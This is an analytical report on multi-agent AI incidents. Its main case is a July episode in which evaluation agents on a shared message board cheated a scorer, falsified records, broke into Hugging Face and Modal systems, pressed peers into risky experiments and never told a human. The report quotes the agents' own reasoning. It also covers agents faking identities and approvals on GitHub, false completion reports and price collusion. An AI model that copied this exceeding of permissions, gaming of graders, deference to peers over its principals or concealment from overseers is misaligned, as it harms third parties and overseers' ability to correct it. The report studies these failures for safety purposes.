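The project to replace the target programs shows how hard these achievements are to judge. METR thinks the plan may have been completely unfounded, because the test might never have fetched a target from the place where agents had stored their versions. But OpenAI says in its technical report that if the system had created or restarted a target after the substitution, it could have loaded and run the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. OpenAI's account is probably the better guide, since OpenAI could examine its own infrastructure and METR had no direct access to it. If it is right,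 creating or restarting a target could have been enough to run a program the agents had chosen on the machines that tested them.

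## How peers drew agents into breaking rules

OpenAI attributes the July incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages between agents that led the recipients away from their goals. It doesn't explain in detail how the messages did this, but METR's excerpts from the agents' reasoning show several ways. Some agents pointed to what others were doing, some took a message as authorisation, and others mentioned a promise, the group or a wish to help.

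### Example and authority

One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", the clearest example of an agent citing a descriptive norm as a reason to break a rule. But it also cited the impossibility of the task, which would have been just as impossible for an agent working alone. The word "continue" suggests that the agent was already taking part in the attack, so its peers' example may have kept it involved but not drawn it in.

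An agent can also learn from others' actions that a method works. Agent 38148c was the first to get private data out of Hugging Face. Another agent, CURRENT, called the discovery "BRILLIANT" and posted its own reproduction. MARB051, which had been working on a way to get code into the scorer, read this and decided that the Hugging Face project mattered more. It switched projects, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the work. METR does not report that anyone urged MARB051 to switch, and the news that the method worked seems to have been enough. Agents that read MARB051's alert, however, received an invitation along with the news.

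An agent could drop its doubts when a message seemed to carry authority. The "GO" with a six-minute deadline had this effect, although it came from another agent that had no right to authorise anything. The deadline had no bearing on whether the action was allowed, but it left less time to ask.

Some agents treated a peer almost as a supervisor. When agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, it wrote that it needed to report to "MARB" immediately. METR infers that MARB051 had probably assigned it to look for them. METR suggests that agents may have taken assignments from peers as instructions, in addition to the original task instructions.

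The agents' training makes it plausible that they would accept assignments from peers. When OpenAI enables its official collaboration features, an assignment from another agent is a normal part of the job. Assignments on the message board looked much the same, but the sender had a different task and no connection to anyone who could approve the work.

### Promises, the group and the wish to help

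The clearest appeals to a promise were in messages to agents that had volunteered for a risky experiment and then had second thoughts. One message ended with "please honor commit". The agent that received it had promised to help other agents deceive the scorer. Breaking that promise would have wronged nobody outside the board, but the agent still treated keeping it as a question of fairness.

Agents readily thought of the board as a group with a claim on them. Its founder described the agents who replied as a collective, and others wrote of a "swarm", a team or their peers. One newcomer reacted with "Wow huge distributed agent swarm" and wondered whether to join the project on resets. METR observed that agents often joined an existing project without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. Another agent went further and reasoned, "We should obey collective," where "obey"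 treats the group as an authority. The "we" is weak evidence that the agent identified with the group, because agents also used the word when they meant only themselves, as when one wrote that "we" had a large budget left.

Agents rarely offered to trade favors explicitly, as one did when it asked for help with monitoring and added "I offer same". A looser sense of obligation to others may have been more common. One agent considered keeping a vulnerability to itself, but thought this might be unfair to others that had their own tasks and deadlines. It also noticed that its instructions didn't cover helping other agents, and that this made the board risky.

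Many agents were willing to help peers even when they expected nothing in return. One was deciding whether to leave behind a program that would report on the scorer after the agent's own run had ended. It wrote of the results, "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Another considered whether a peer's success would improve its own score, concluded that helping would be altruistic, and noted that it had plenty of budget left. METR looked for free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while encouraging others to do work that benefited everyone, but didn't notice any.

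On the board, helping a peer often meant giving it a way to cheat or to enter a system that neither agent had permission to use. An agent's wish to help a peer, usually a good quality, could therefore lead it to break rules even when nobody pressed it to.

### Self-risking experiments

An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face could hope to find something useful for its own task, but an agent that took part in a self-risking experiment expected to gain nothing and might lose its chance of passing. These experiments are the best place to look for peer pressure because the agent's interests conflicted with the group's.

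Agents seem to have needed little urging to try the earliest experiments once an agent called 49903 had suggested them. These experiments used programs that reported on the scorer after an agent had stopped. A malfunction could have interrupted the scoring and caused the agent to fail. Some agents set off their own programs by accident and apologised to the board for the false alarm.

Agent 49903, which had suggested the experiments to others, prepared a more ambitious program for its own submission that would also interfere with the scoring. It estimated that this might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent and would help only if its existing answer was wrong, which was unlikely. It put its own task first, writing "Don't" and deleting the program minutes before submitting.

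PHASEONE[big] later appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left, whose runs would soon end anyway. The recruiters also argued that many of these agents could no longer pass because they had been "poisoned" by seeing their flag. They contrasted this small or non-existent loss with the benefit to hundreds of others. METR says that recruiters sometimes applied significant pressure, but doesn't say how many agents they approached or how many declined.

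Agents other than recruiters also asked for volunteers. In one early case, an agent reported that its environment had reset itself. Others wanted to know whether they could cause a reset deliberately, and 62370 urged 53927 to try, writing "YES PLEASE VOLUNTEER". It advised 53927 to make a backup and announce its method first, and acknowledged that the test would put its small remaining budget at risk. It added that others would be watching the board. 53927 agreed and promised to report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment, without a report.

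Over the next ten minutes, other agents wrote first that the loss was probably permanent and then that it was confirmed, and told everyone not to repeat the test. After that, agents were much more cautious about forcing resets. Peer influence restrained agents here, although the warnings were about losing agents and not about whether the test was allowed.

On the evening of 9 July, ARVO66040 told agents to stop a different experiment, which involved tampering with their own records, because all the volunteers had suddenly gone quiet. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not confirm that the experiment caused the seven agents to stop.

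#### The "permadeath" exchange

Another group of experiments tested whether one of the board's easier replacement programs would load if an agent took down its target. An agent that did this could not restore the original, so it expected to fail its task if no replacement loaded.

In one exchange, an agent authorised a volunteer to go ahead only "if you accept permadeath". In video games, permadeath means a character who dies can't come back. The volunteer believed it was poisoned and could do nothing to fix this. It noted that it had explicit approval on that condition, wrote "Team asks test," and decided to run the experiment. METR does not report the result, and isn't sure whether the replacement was an easier version of the target or only a dummy for testing the mechanism.

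The pressure in this exchange was fairly mild. The authorising agent stated the downside and left the choice to the volunteer. But the volunteer counted the team's request and the conditional approval among its reasons, even though neither made the experiment more likely to work.

#### KAM1196A

KAM1196A promised to take part in a similar experiment, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. ARVO36861B replied that KAM1196A was poisoned and so faced "NO scoring value loss", while the information would save hundreds, and ended the message with "please honor commit".

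KAM1196A was still reluctant, calling the step irreversible and writing that its "gut says don't throw away" the budget it had left. It listed "continuity and fairness", the value of the result to many other agents, and its own reduced prospects as reasons to go ahead, and concluded, "We'll honor." This is the clearest case of pressure in METR's report, because the agent had tried to delay, another agent reminded it of its promise, and it then gave that promise as a reason for going ahead.

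METR could not confirm that KAM1196A went through with the experiment. The investigators added the case after leaving OpenAI's premises, and they pieced together ARVO36861B's message from two fragments that they are not certain belong together. METR describes the experiment as an attempt to take down the target, but the message could also be a request to submit a deliberately wrong answer.

#### EARLY[big]

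EARLY[big] was an unusual target for recruitment because it had a very large budget left. Other agents wanted it to end its run early so that a program it left behind could report on the scorer. It knew it was poisoned but still thought this was a poor trade, reasoning, "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" By "oracle" it probably meant the information the experiment would produce.

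Others told it to "GO" and "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR found the case late in its investigation and could not determine how the experiment turned out.

EARLY[big] already knew that it was poisoned when it first objected, so the fact it relied on at the end was not new. The change in between seems to have been that other agents urged it to go ahead, though EARLY[big] does not mention the urging in its final reasoning. METR quotes only parts of the exchange, however, and the other agents may also have given EARLY[big] new information.

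#### What the agents gave up

The recruiters' main argument was false, since a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. If ARVO36861B was asking for a deliberately wrong answer, it was asking KAM1196A to give up a pass. The recruiters probably believed what they said. An agent that understood the scorer would have had a good reason to refuse them and no need for the experiments.

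In all three cases, peers persuaded an agent to risk or give up its own task for a forbidden project. The three agents were already using the board and had seen their flags by an unintended route, so the cases do not show pressure turning an agent that kept to the rules into one that broke them. The attack on Hugging Face provides better evidence of how agents came to break a rule they had not broken before, and hundreds of them did so within hours.

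### How the attack drew agents in

METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. These agents had had time to settle into other projects, so most of them switched from those projects to take part. Agents that found the board during the attack also joined very quickly.

About 20 per cent of the agents were already taking part when 38148c's method was confirmed on 11 July. The share climbed steeply at about 06:00, and the largest number of agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. Participation surged again around noon, as hundreds of agents began looking for a way to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 16:00, about 90 per cent of the messages that METR's classifier rated highly important concerned the attack.

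Requests for help had much less effect than a method that worked. Most agents stayed with their own projects when the board's founder asked for credentials, and even after 38148c posted some. They joined in when they saw that the attack could produce results. But success also brought alerts, assignments and a growing crowd of participants, so the timing alone can't show which of these mattered most. Part of the rise also happened simply because there was little for most agents to join until someone had found a way in and shared it.

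The share of agents that broke into anything themselves may be far below 90 per cent, because METR's classifier counted any activity that clearly served the attack, including searching the internet for exposed credentials. Some of the agents it counted may also have taken part only briefly.

The 533 agents were also not typical of those in OpenAI's tests, because an agent still on the board on 11 July was likely to be stuck and to have a large budget. An agent with a solvable task might have reacted differently to the same messages.

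Even if all 533 had joined the attack, more than 160 of the roughly 700 participants must have come from outside that group. Some reached the board shortly before the attack or during it. These newcomers had spent little or no time working with the others, so agents did not need to have been in the group for long to join the attack.

### What the joiners wanted

To find out why agents joined, METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00. The copies tagged each reason an agent appeared to have, so one agent could receive several tags.

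| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Direct assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

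The tags add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four tags. When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it picked understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might look for another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail.

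Most of the agents seem to have expected some benefit to their own task. Only a quarter had an assignment or a place in a division of labour, and about a fifth wanted to help others. These tags may understate concern for the group, since the 66 agents that wanted "shared" infrastructure or credentials may have wanted them partly for everyone. Still, the table offers little evidence that agents joined mainly because others pressed them. Pressure through urging, promises or deadlines is documented mainly in the self-risking cases.

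The table can't show how many agents joined because they saw others doing so. It has no row for that reason, which doesn't fit easily into any of the existing rows. The analysis also included no agents that stayed out, so we can't tell whether the joiners were unusual in wanting information about the scorer, which nearly every agent on the board wanted. The sample comes from a single hour, when the attack was already producing results. The agents that had searched for credentials a day earlier, with no proof that they would find anything useful, may have had different reasons.

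Peers may also be the reason an agent expects to benefit. The joiners were interested in the scorer because they mistakenly believed it would reject their flags, a belief that agents on the board kept passing on to one another. Some agents also thought that part of the scorer, or the target programs, might be on Hugging Face's servers. METR could not work out why some believed this about the targets.

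METR thinks agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something interesting to share. For example, JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, knew that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing. It still hoped other records might exist, and reasoned that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." It added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". Such a weak prospect would hardly justify breaking into a company's servers, so it's reasonable to suspect that the activity around these agents made the attack seem more worthwhile or more acceptable, though the table neither confirms this nor rules it out.

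### Reading motives from reasoning text

This evidence about motives all comes from what agents wrote before they acted. The text shows which considerations an agent wrote down, but not which ones changed its decision. EARLY[big] gave its own poor prospects as the reason for its choice, though it had already known about them when it objected. An agent may also list three reasons when one would have been enough, or find reasons for something it was going to do anyway.

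Omissions from an agent's reasoning are just as hard to interpret. Many agents took up work on the board with little deliberation. If these agents were following their peers, peer influence would have been strongest in the cases where the transcripts contain the least reasoning about it, so a count of stated motives will tend to miss it.

The agents may have been candid in their written reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but METR found no evidence that they altered their reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were even logged. METR suggests that this lack of concern may come from training, since OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to judge its reasoning has little incentive to disguise it, though it could still be mistaken about its own reasons.

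METR chose its 30 verbatim excerpts for their importance, so striking exchanges such as the one about "permadeath" probably take up more room in its report than they did on the board. METR's paraphrases are sometimes uncertain because the investigators did not always understand the original. OpenAI's technical report offers little to check them against because, as the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out, it includes essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words.

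## Why objections stayed local and no human was told

Agents in the July case often recognised that they were breaking the rules. A few acted on it, but none of them told a human. Some left the board's projects, others carried on but ruled out particular steps, and one blocked a peer's plan.

METR searched transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found many. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face or cheating in some other way was part of its task. Even so, METR judges that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

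That judgement rests partly on a small sample. To save time, the investigators ran this search on only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the 285 or so that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. They later ran twelve searches over the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, but none was for refusals, so nobody knows how many agents objected or left.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, so at most 53 stayed out. Some of those may have been busy with other projects or have stopped running, rather than objecting to the attack. The 53 also excludes agents that joined briefly and then left because they thought the attack was wrong, since METR counted them as participants.

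### Agents that left or held back

OpenAI quotes two agents that "walked away" from the board. One saw that others were gaining control of Hugging Face servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." The other called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided not to take part. METR describes a third agent that found a Hugging Face account, worked out that another agent was probably using it to upload malicious datasets, and decided to stay away.

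An agent that left in this way changed its own behaviour but probably had little effect on other agents'. They couldn't see its reasoning, and they couldn't have told from the board whether it had refused or run out of budget.

At least one agent refused publicly. It posted "I_DECLINE_public_HF_RCE_as_offtask_prodethical", apparently meaning that it would not run commands on Hugging Face's servers because this was outside its task and raised ethical problems. The refusal might have influenced agents that read it, since *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* found that one honest agent could reduce cheating among others. OpenAI does not report whether any agent changed its behavior after reading the post.

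OpenAI cites the post as an example of some agents taking "destructive actions" to stop the transfer of private data, but the post contains only a refusal. OpenAI doesn't explain what the agents destroyed or whether they stopped the transfer. If the claim is right, a few agents not only left but interfered with their peers, though they probably had no permission for that either.

Other agents stayed in the attack but limited what they would do. One had a key to a cloud management service that would have let it reboot or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It held back because it judged this to be outside its task and ethically very risky, and as far as METR knows, it never rebooted or deleted anything. But it kept investigating Hugging Face's systems with credentials it had no right to use. METR found a few other agents that made minor changes for ethical reasons and otherwise carried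 on.

The agent with the key stopped before doing anything that might have caused visible damage. This restraint was of some benefit to Hugging Face, but the agent had gone beyond its permission much earlier, because its task covered only the program it had been told to attack.

### The vetoed email

The clearest case of one agent stopping another involved an email. Agents had broken into a customer's sandbox on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and were using it to reach the internet. One agent noticed that the sandbox also held email credentials. It wanted access to a private dataset and considered sending the owner a polite email explaining the research and asking for approval.

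The agent then questioned whether this was appropriate, writing that "Direct emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up access or information. In a post to the team, which OpenAI quotes in part, the agent offered to send "ONE polite email", flagged an "ETHICAL SOCIAL ENGINEERING CONCERN" and asked for "team CONSENT or VETO".

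The reply came from 38148c, the agent that had posted the Hugging Face credentials and found a way to get private data out of the company's servers. According to METR, it considered whether the email would go against the task, and concluded that the email was probably unwanted contact or social engineering. It posted a veto telling the first agent not to email the owner through the hacked sandbox. The first agent accepted this at once, reasoning, "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

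The first agent stopped after a single objection because it already had doubts, asked before acting and waited for an answer. The agent that allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes gave its peers too little time to object, and an agent that didn't ask at all could act before anyone objected.

The veto also did not address the larger violation. In its reasoning, 38148c planned to advise the other agent to get data only through Hugging Face directly, so it objected to the method but not to obtaining the data. Both agents seem to have found emailing a stranger more troubling than the hacked sandbox they would have sent the email from. The email might even have done some good, since a puzzled researcher could have asked where it came from.

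### The search for reports to humans

METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered or tried to alert humans to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by agents. The search produced ten hits. METR counts three to six of these as real examples, which is fewer than one transcript in 200. In each, the agent briefly considered telling someone but didn't.

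The finding that no agent reported the attack is more reliable than the count of agents that considered doing so. Sol may have missed other agents that considered it, especially as it tended to side with the agents it was reading about. It is less likely to have missed a report, because an agent would have had to act to send one. OpenAI's account of how it discovered the incident doesn't mention a warning from an agent either.

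Sol also identified the agents' main reasons for not reporting. One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials, but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised that it was looking at evidence of a "massive real HF security breach" and wrote, "We can notify? No user." It decided not to use the secrets it had found. A third was confident that agents were using someone's data without permission. It thought it should stop and perhaps report this, but concluded that it couldn't report anything externally.

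METR notes that agents did not try to find a way to report, even after making remarks like these.

Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as a reasonable authority. One saw a private key in some logs, where another agent had presumably exposed it, and posted a call for urgent containment. The agents reading the board could perhaps have dealt with the key. But many of them were taking part in the activity that a human would have wanted to know about, so posting there was a poor substitute for telling a person.

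### Why no agent told a human

The agents had no obvious way to reach a person, and this seems to have stopped at least two of those that considered it. But it was probably not the main obstacle, because hardly any agents thought about reporting at all. Those that did gave up without searching for a route, although agents on the board had internet access and spent days looking for ways around other obstacles. An agent that took the rules seriously might have been reluctant to send a warning from a hacked machine, but no agent mentions this in the examples METR gives.

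Training may better explain why agents so rarely thought of warning a human. An agent in training earns a reward when the scorer accepts its result, so it gains nothing by warning a human unless the designers reward that too. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded an agent for dismissing a doubt. This agent, which copied the hidden software library, had asked itself whether that was allowed and answered, "We just need solve. Fine."

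If training is the main cause, copies of the same model should rarely report misconduct even when they work alone, and giving them a reporting tool should make little difference until training rewards its use. METR could not check either prediction without access to IM1.

A third possibility is that each agent assumed another would tell a human. People in a crowd may fail to call for help for the same reason, and here hundreds of agents were reading the same posts. If so, agents should become less likely to report as the group grows, and some should mention that others could do it. None of the reasons METR lists refers to other agents reporting. "That's not my task" comes closest, but an agent working alone could say the same. For now, this explanation is a guess based on how people behave.

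Agents could also settle doubts through the board by asking for consent, looking for a hold or waiting for a GO. One agent that was waiting for JAN183411, a leader of the attack, planned to "ask permission" from the group. If agents accepted this procedure as a substitute for real authorisation, their doubts would appear as questions to peers, and some did. Examples include the email exchange and the agent that checked for holds before looking at what its cloud credentials could open.

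The agents that walked away didn't tell a human either, as far as METR's search shows. But the procedure can't explain their silence, because they had rejected what the group was doing and so had no reason to treat its consent as sufficient.

Agents might also have kept quiet to protect the attack. METR found one agent that considered withholding a method from the board for a while, partly to avoid a "service patch", which suggests it may have been thinking about how people would respond. But METR found very little other reasoning about avoiding detection by humans. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Since the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, a widespread effort to keep humans from finding out would probably have left more evidence.

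The best-fitting explanation is that training made the agents unlikely to think of reporting to a human, and the lack of an obvious way to report discouraged the few that thought of it. The board's consent procedure may have mattered mainly for agents that had doubts but wanted to stay in the group.

A report to a human might not have ended the activity. When OpenAI staff recognised the first message board in June, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An agent's warning would have had to reach someone who understood its importance and had the authority to act.

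### Testing whether agents report their peers

Experiments could separate these explanations better than the July transcripts can. Researchers could show agents the same evidence of misconduct when they work alone and in groups of different sizes. If agents reported it less often in larger groups, that would support the idea that responsibility was spread too thinly. Giving half of the agents a reporting tool would show how much the lack of one mattered. Researchers could also give only some groups a procedure for consent, to see whether agents use it instead of telling a human.

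Researchers have studied the related topic of whistleblowing by AI agents, for example in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) by Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao, Guido Bergman and Asa Cooper, which *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites. But an agent that reports its user or a company is in a different position from one that reports its peers, which may be copies of the same model and may be helping it with its task. Even if agents often reported people, that would not show that they would report the group they work with.

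After the incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. A model could do well on this test by staying out of an attack, even if it told no one about the agents that had joined. OpenAI's planned changes to training include teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions and rewarding them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent trained this way might leave a board like the one in July sooner, but it could still fail to tell a human what the others were doing.

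## Other populations of agents

The July case involved one company's agents, most of them copies of a single model, working on a single benchmark. METR notes in a footnote that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. It cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

### Agents that met on GitHub

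AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in late July, in which each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these runs used Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only by invitation, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol.

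About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. These figures are a poor guide to how each model behaves on its own, because some agents found and used what others had left behind.

AISI's public account has only two sentences on communication between the agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. AISI describes the agents as independent and says it was testing them at the same time. It does not call the arrangement a message board or say how many agents took part.

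According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, which covers AISI's longer technical report, agents in separate sessions found one another through GitHub and began sharing credentials. One agent wrote rules of engagement in a shared repository. It advised the others on how to avoid using up their shared allowance of requests and asked them to share any solutions. The July agents' holds served a similar purpose when they protected a shared queue.

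iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the credentials for its own GitHub account so that others on the same test could use them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post, says only that the agent "exposed" them, which could mean an accident. The instructions for reuse that AISI mentions make deliberate sharing more likely. Chaos Labs also writes that agents in other runs took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. If so, METR's description is accurate. Chaos Labs argues in the same post that people exaggerate the danger of AI swarms, so it had little reason to play this up.

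These agents had an easier start than OpenAI's because they already had internet access. They only had to guess that other agents were attempting the same challenge and would look in the same public place.

#### What passed between them

Credentials, files and instructions clearly passed from one agent to another. It is less clear whether a willingness to break rules passed with them. The best evidence is the single Sol run that went out of bounds. Chaos Labs reports that a Sol agent found the Mythos 5 agent's credentials and used its account, then registered with outside services and put an attack tool online. AISI attributes both of Sol's unsanctioned actions to one run, so the only Sol agent out of 35 that went out of bounds appears to have already taken over a peer's account.

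That suggests the peer had an influence but does not prove it. An agent that searches widely for a way around an obstacle is more likely both to find a stranger's credentials and to act out of scope. Four Mythos 5 runs also put attack tools online through similar services, and iTnews reports that they did so independently.

The most serious activity does not seem to have spread. One Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, in a run that Chaos Labs says lasted more than 30 hours, but a maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. Nothing in its account suggests that this agent recruited others, as the July coordinators did, or that agents held one another to promises. The contact on GitHub looks more like the early weeks of OpenAI's first board, when agents left notes and files for strangers.

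The agent did invent some peers, however. It used a second GitHub account to endorse its own code. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), summarizes the agent's reasoning, including a plan to delay a comment so that it "reads as independent feedback". The agent also left a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the change had approval. The agents that said "GO" in July lacked the authority to give permission but may have meant what they said, whereas this agent deliberately fabricated approval. An agent that relies on its peers' approval could be misled by either kind.

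#### Whether the agents broke a rule

It is less clear than in July that these agents broke rules they knew about. AISI published its instructions to them, and Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concludes that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break any. AISI concedes that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or using the open internet in this way. But Chaos Labs notes that the instructions identified which networks were in scope and which were not.

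In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope, much like the impossible tasks in July. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

Schneier's reading concerns the wording of the instructions, but an agent can also violate an ethical limit that it recognises. The agent with the malicious code used false identities to hide, and after someone spotted the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests it knew that people would object. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, however, it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, even though it judged GitHub to be "genuinely real". AISI is still uncertain how far the agent understood that it was acting in the real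 world.

AISI mentions no instruction against agents messaging each other, so an agent that used the unsanctioned channel was not necessarily ignoring a rule.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a site built for agents to communicate with each other. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic communities, commenting, and voting posts up or down. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that claimed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. By those figures, over a million agents had never started a post, so the number of registered agents greatly overstates how many are active.

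The agents also work outside the platform, for example as personal assistants or coding agents, so the rules they might break are mostly those set by their owners. An agent that tries out a tip from Moltbook may have access to its owner's files when it does.

Owners also shape what the agents post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) states that the agents are "not fully autonomous" and have delegated agency, meaning that a human writes instructions and software carries them out while interacting with other agents and the platform. One person's instructions can reach other people's agents this way.

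This makes it hard to identify spread from the posts alone. If a hundred agents recommend the same unsafe tool, they may have copied one another, but their owners may also have installed the same configuration, or one person may run all hundred. A reader also cannot be sure that an agent wrote a given post. Agents register with an access key and, according to *When Agents Talk*, must solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites normally use to keep programs out. Neither check would stop a human from writing the text.

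#### Which posts agents see

*When Agents Talk* argues that malicious instructions could move through Moltbook and reach large numbers of agents. How many they reach would depend heavily on how the platform ranks posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

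If agents mostly read what others have voted for, nearly all risky posts will have very few readers, and a few may have a great many. The average rate of risky posts would then be a poor measure of the danger, since one popular post could matter more than thousands that hardly any agent reads. The July board had no votes, and its readers all saw the same list. Votes also show approval, which the July agents could see only in replies. An agent that sees a high score on a post about evading an owner's restrictions could infer that other agents know the method and approve of it.

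#### Correction and caution

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines risky instruction sharing and norm enforcement on the platform. Public posts can show how agents reply to a risky instruction, but an agent that carries one out does so on its owner's computer, where other users of the platform can't see it. Similarly, a warning in the replies shows that one agent objected, but agents that read the warning and decided against the instruction may leave no trace. METR could learn more in July because it had the transcripts.

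Owners can also tell their agents to distrust other agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of how personality, model and guardrails affect agents, includes a set of instructions for Moltbook called SENTINEL. These tell the agent not to follow instructions in other agents' posts, to disengage if another agent tries to get it to do something unusual, and to do nothing when in doubt.

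Such rules might protect an agent from its peers, but they would do little to protect others on the platform. Under SENTINEL, the agent is also supposed to avoid provocative posts and controversial positions, so an agent that recognised a dangerous instruction would have reason to keep quiet about it. The July agents that left the board behaved in much the same way. If every cautious agent follows rules like these, the agents that still reply to a risky post will tend to be the less cautious ones.

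### Experiments with shared workspaces

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had memories that lasted between conversations, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them under benign and hostile conditions. In the eleven resulting case studies, some agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

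The study also found weaknesses that let someone pose as another user, a problem that the July agents tried to solve with signatures. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A false report could mislead other agents as well as the owner if they took it as evidence that a method worked.

The study was an exploratory search for failures, so it shows that unsafe practices can pass between agents but not how often they do. Some of the researchers' attacks failed. Humans also took part and sometimes tried to cause trouble, so the results are weak evidence about what the agents would have taught one another on their own.

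The agents in Anthropic's own experiments had more autonomy. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one experiment in which the operator provided a forum for the agents to use. Each of the 45 agents had its own virtual machine and the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

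A team of agents running Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search, and within those parts the two methods were about equally efficient. The team built its own tools, and its members learned to specialise. Anthropic reports no rule-breaking, though it was measuring how many flaws the agents found. The team members were copies of one model that shared a board and worked on security problems, as the July agents were, but unlike many of the July agents, they had a task they could do and permission to work together.

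#### The same choice without a message

Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice when nobody has suggested it. In one experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on the subject. Copies could also settle on the same forbidden shortcut without anyone suggesting it.

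Keeping such agents apart does not always prevent trouble. When agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, each repeatedly submitted requests to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum might help in such cases, depending on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to cooperate.

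A pricing experiment had a similar result. Between three and eight agents with the same costs sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Under these conditions, sellers would normally undercut one another until prices approached cost. But by the third round, the agents had used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

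Anthropic calls this collusion as well. Matching prices could also result from copies of one model making the same calculation, so they are weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements. In either case, removing only the private channel would not have restored competition.

All of these groups consisted of Claude models. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and developers, but it reports no tests of mixed groups in this work. Variety might make it less likely that every agent takes the same bad step at once, but it did not prevent a Sol agent from using an account that a Mythos 5 agent had left on GitHub.

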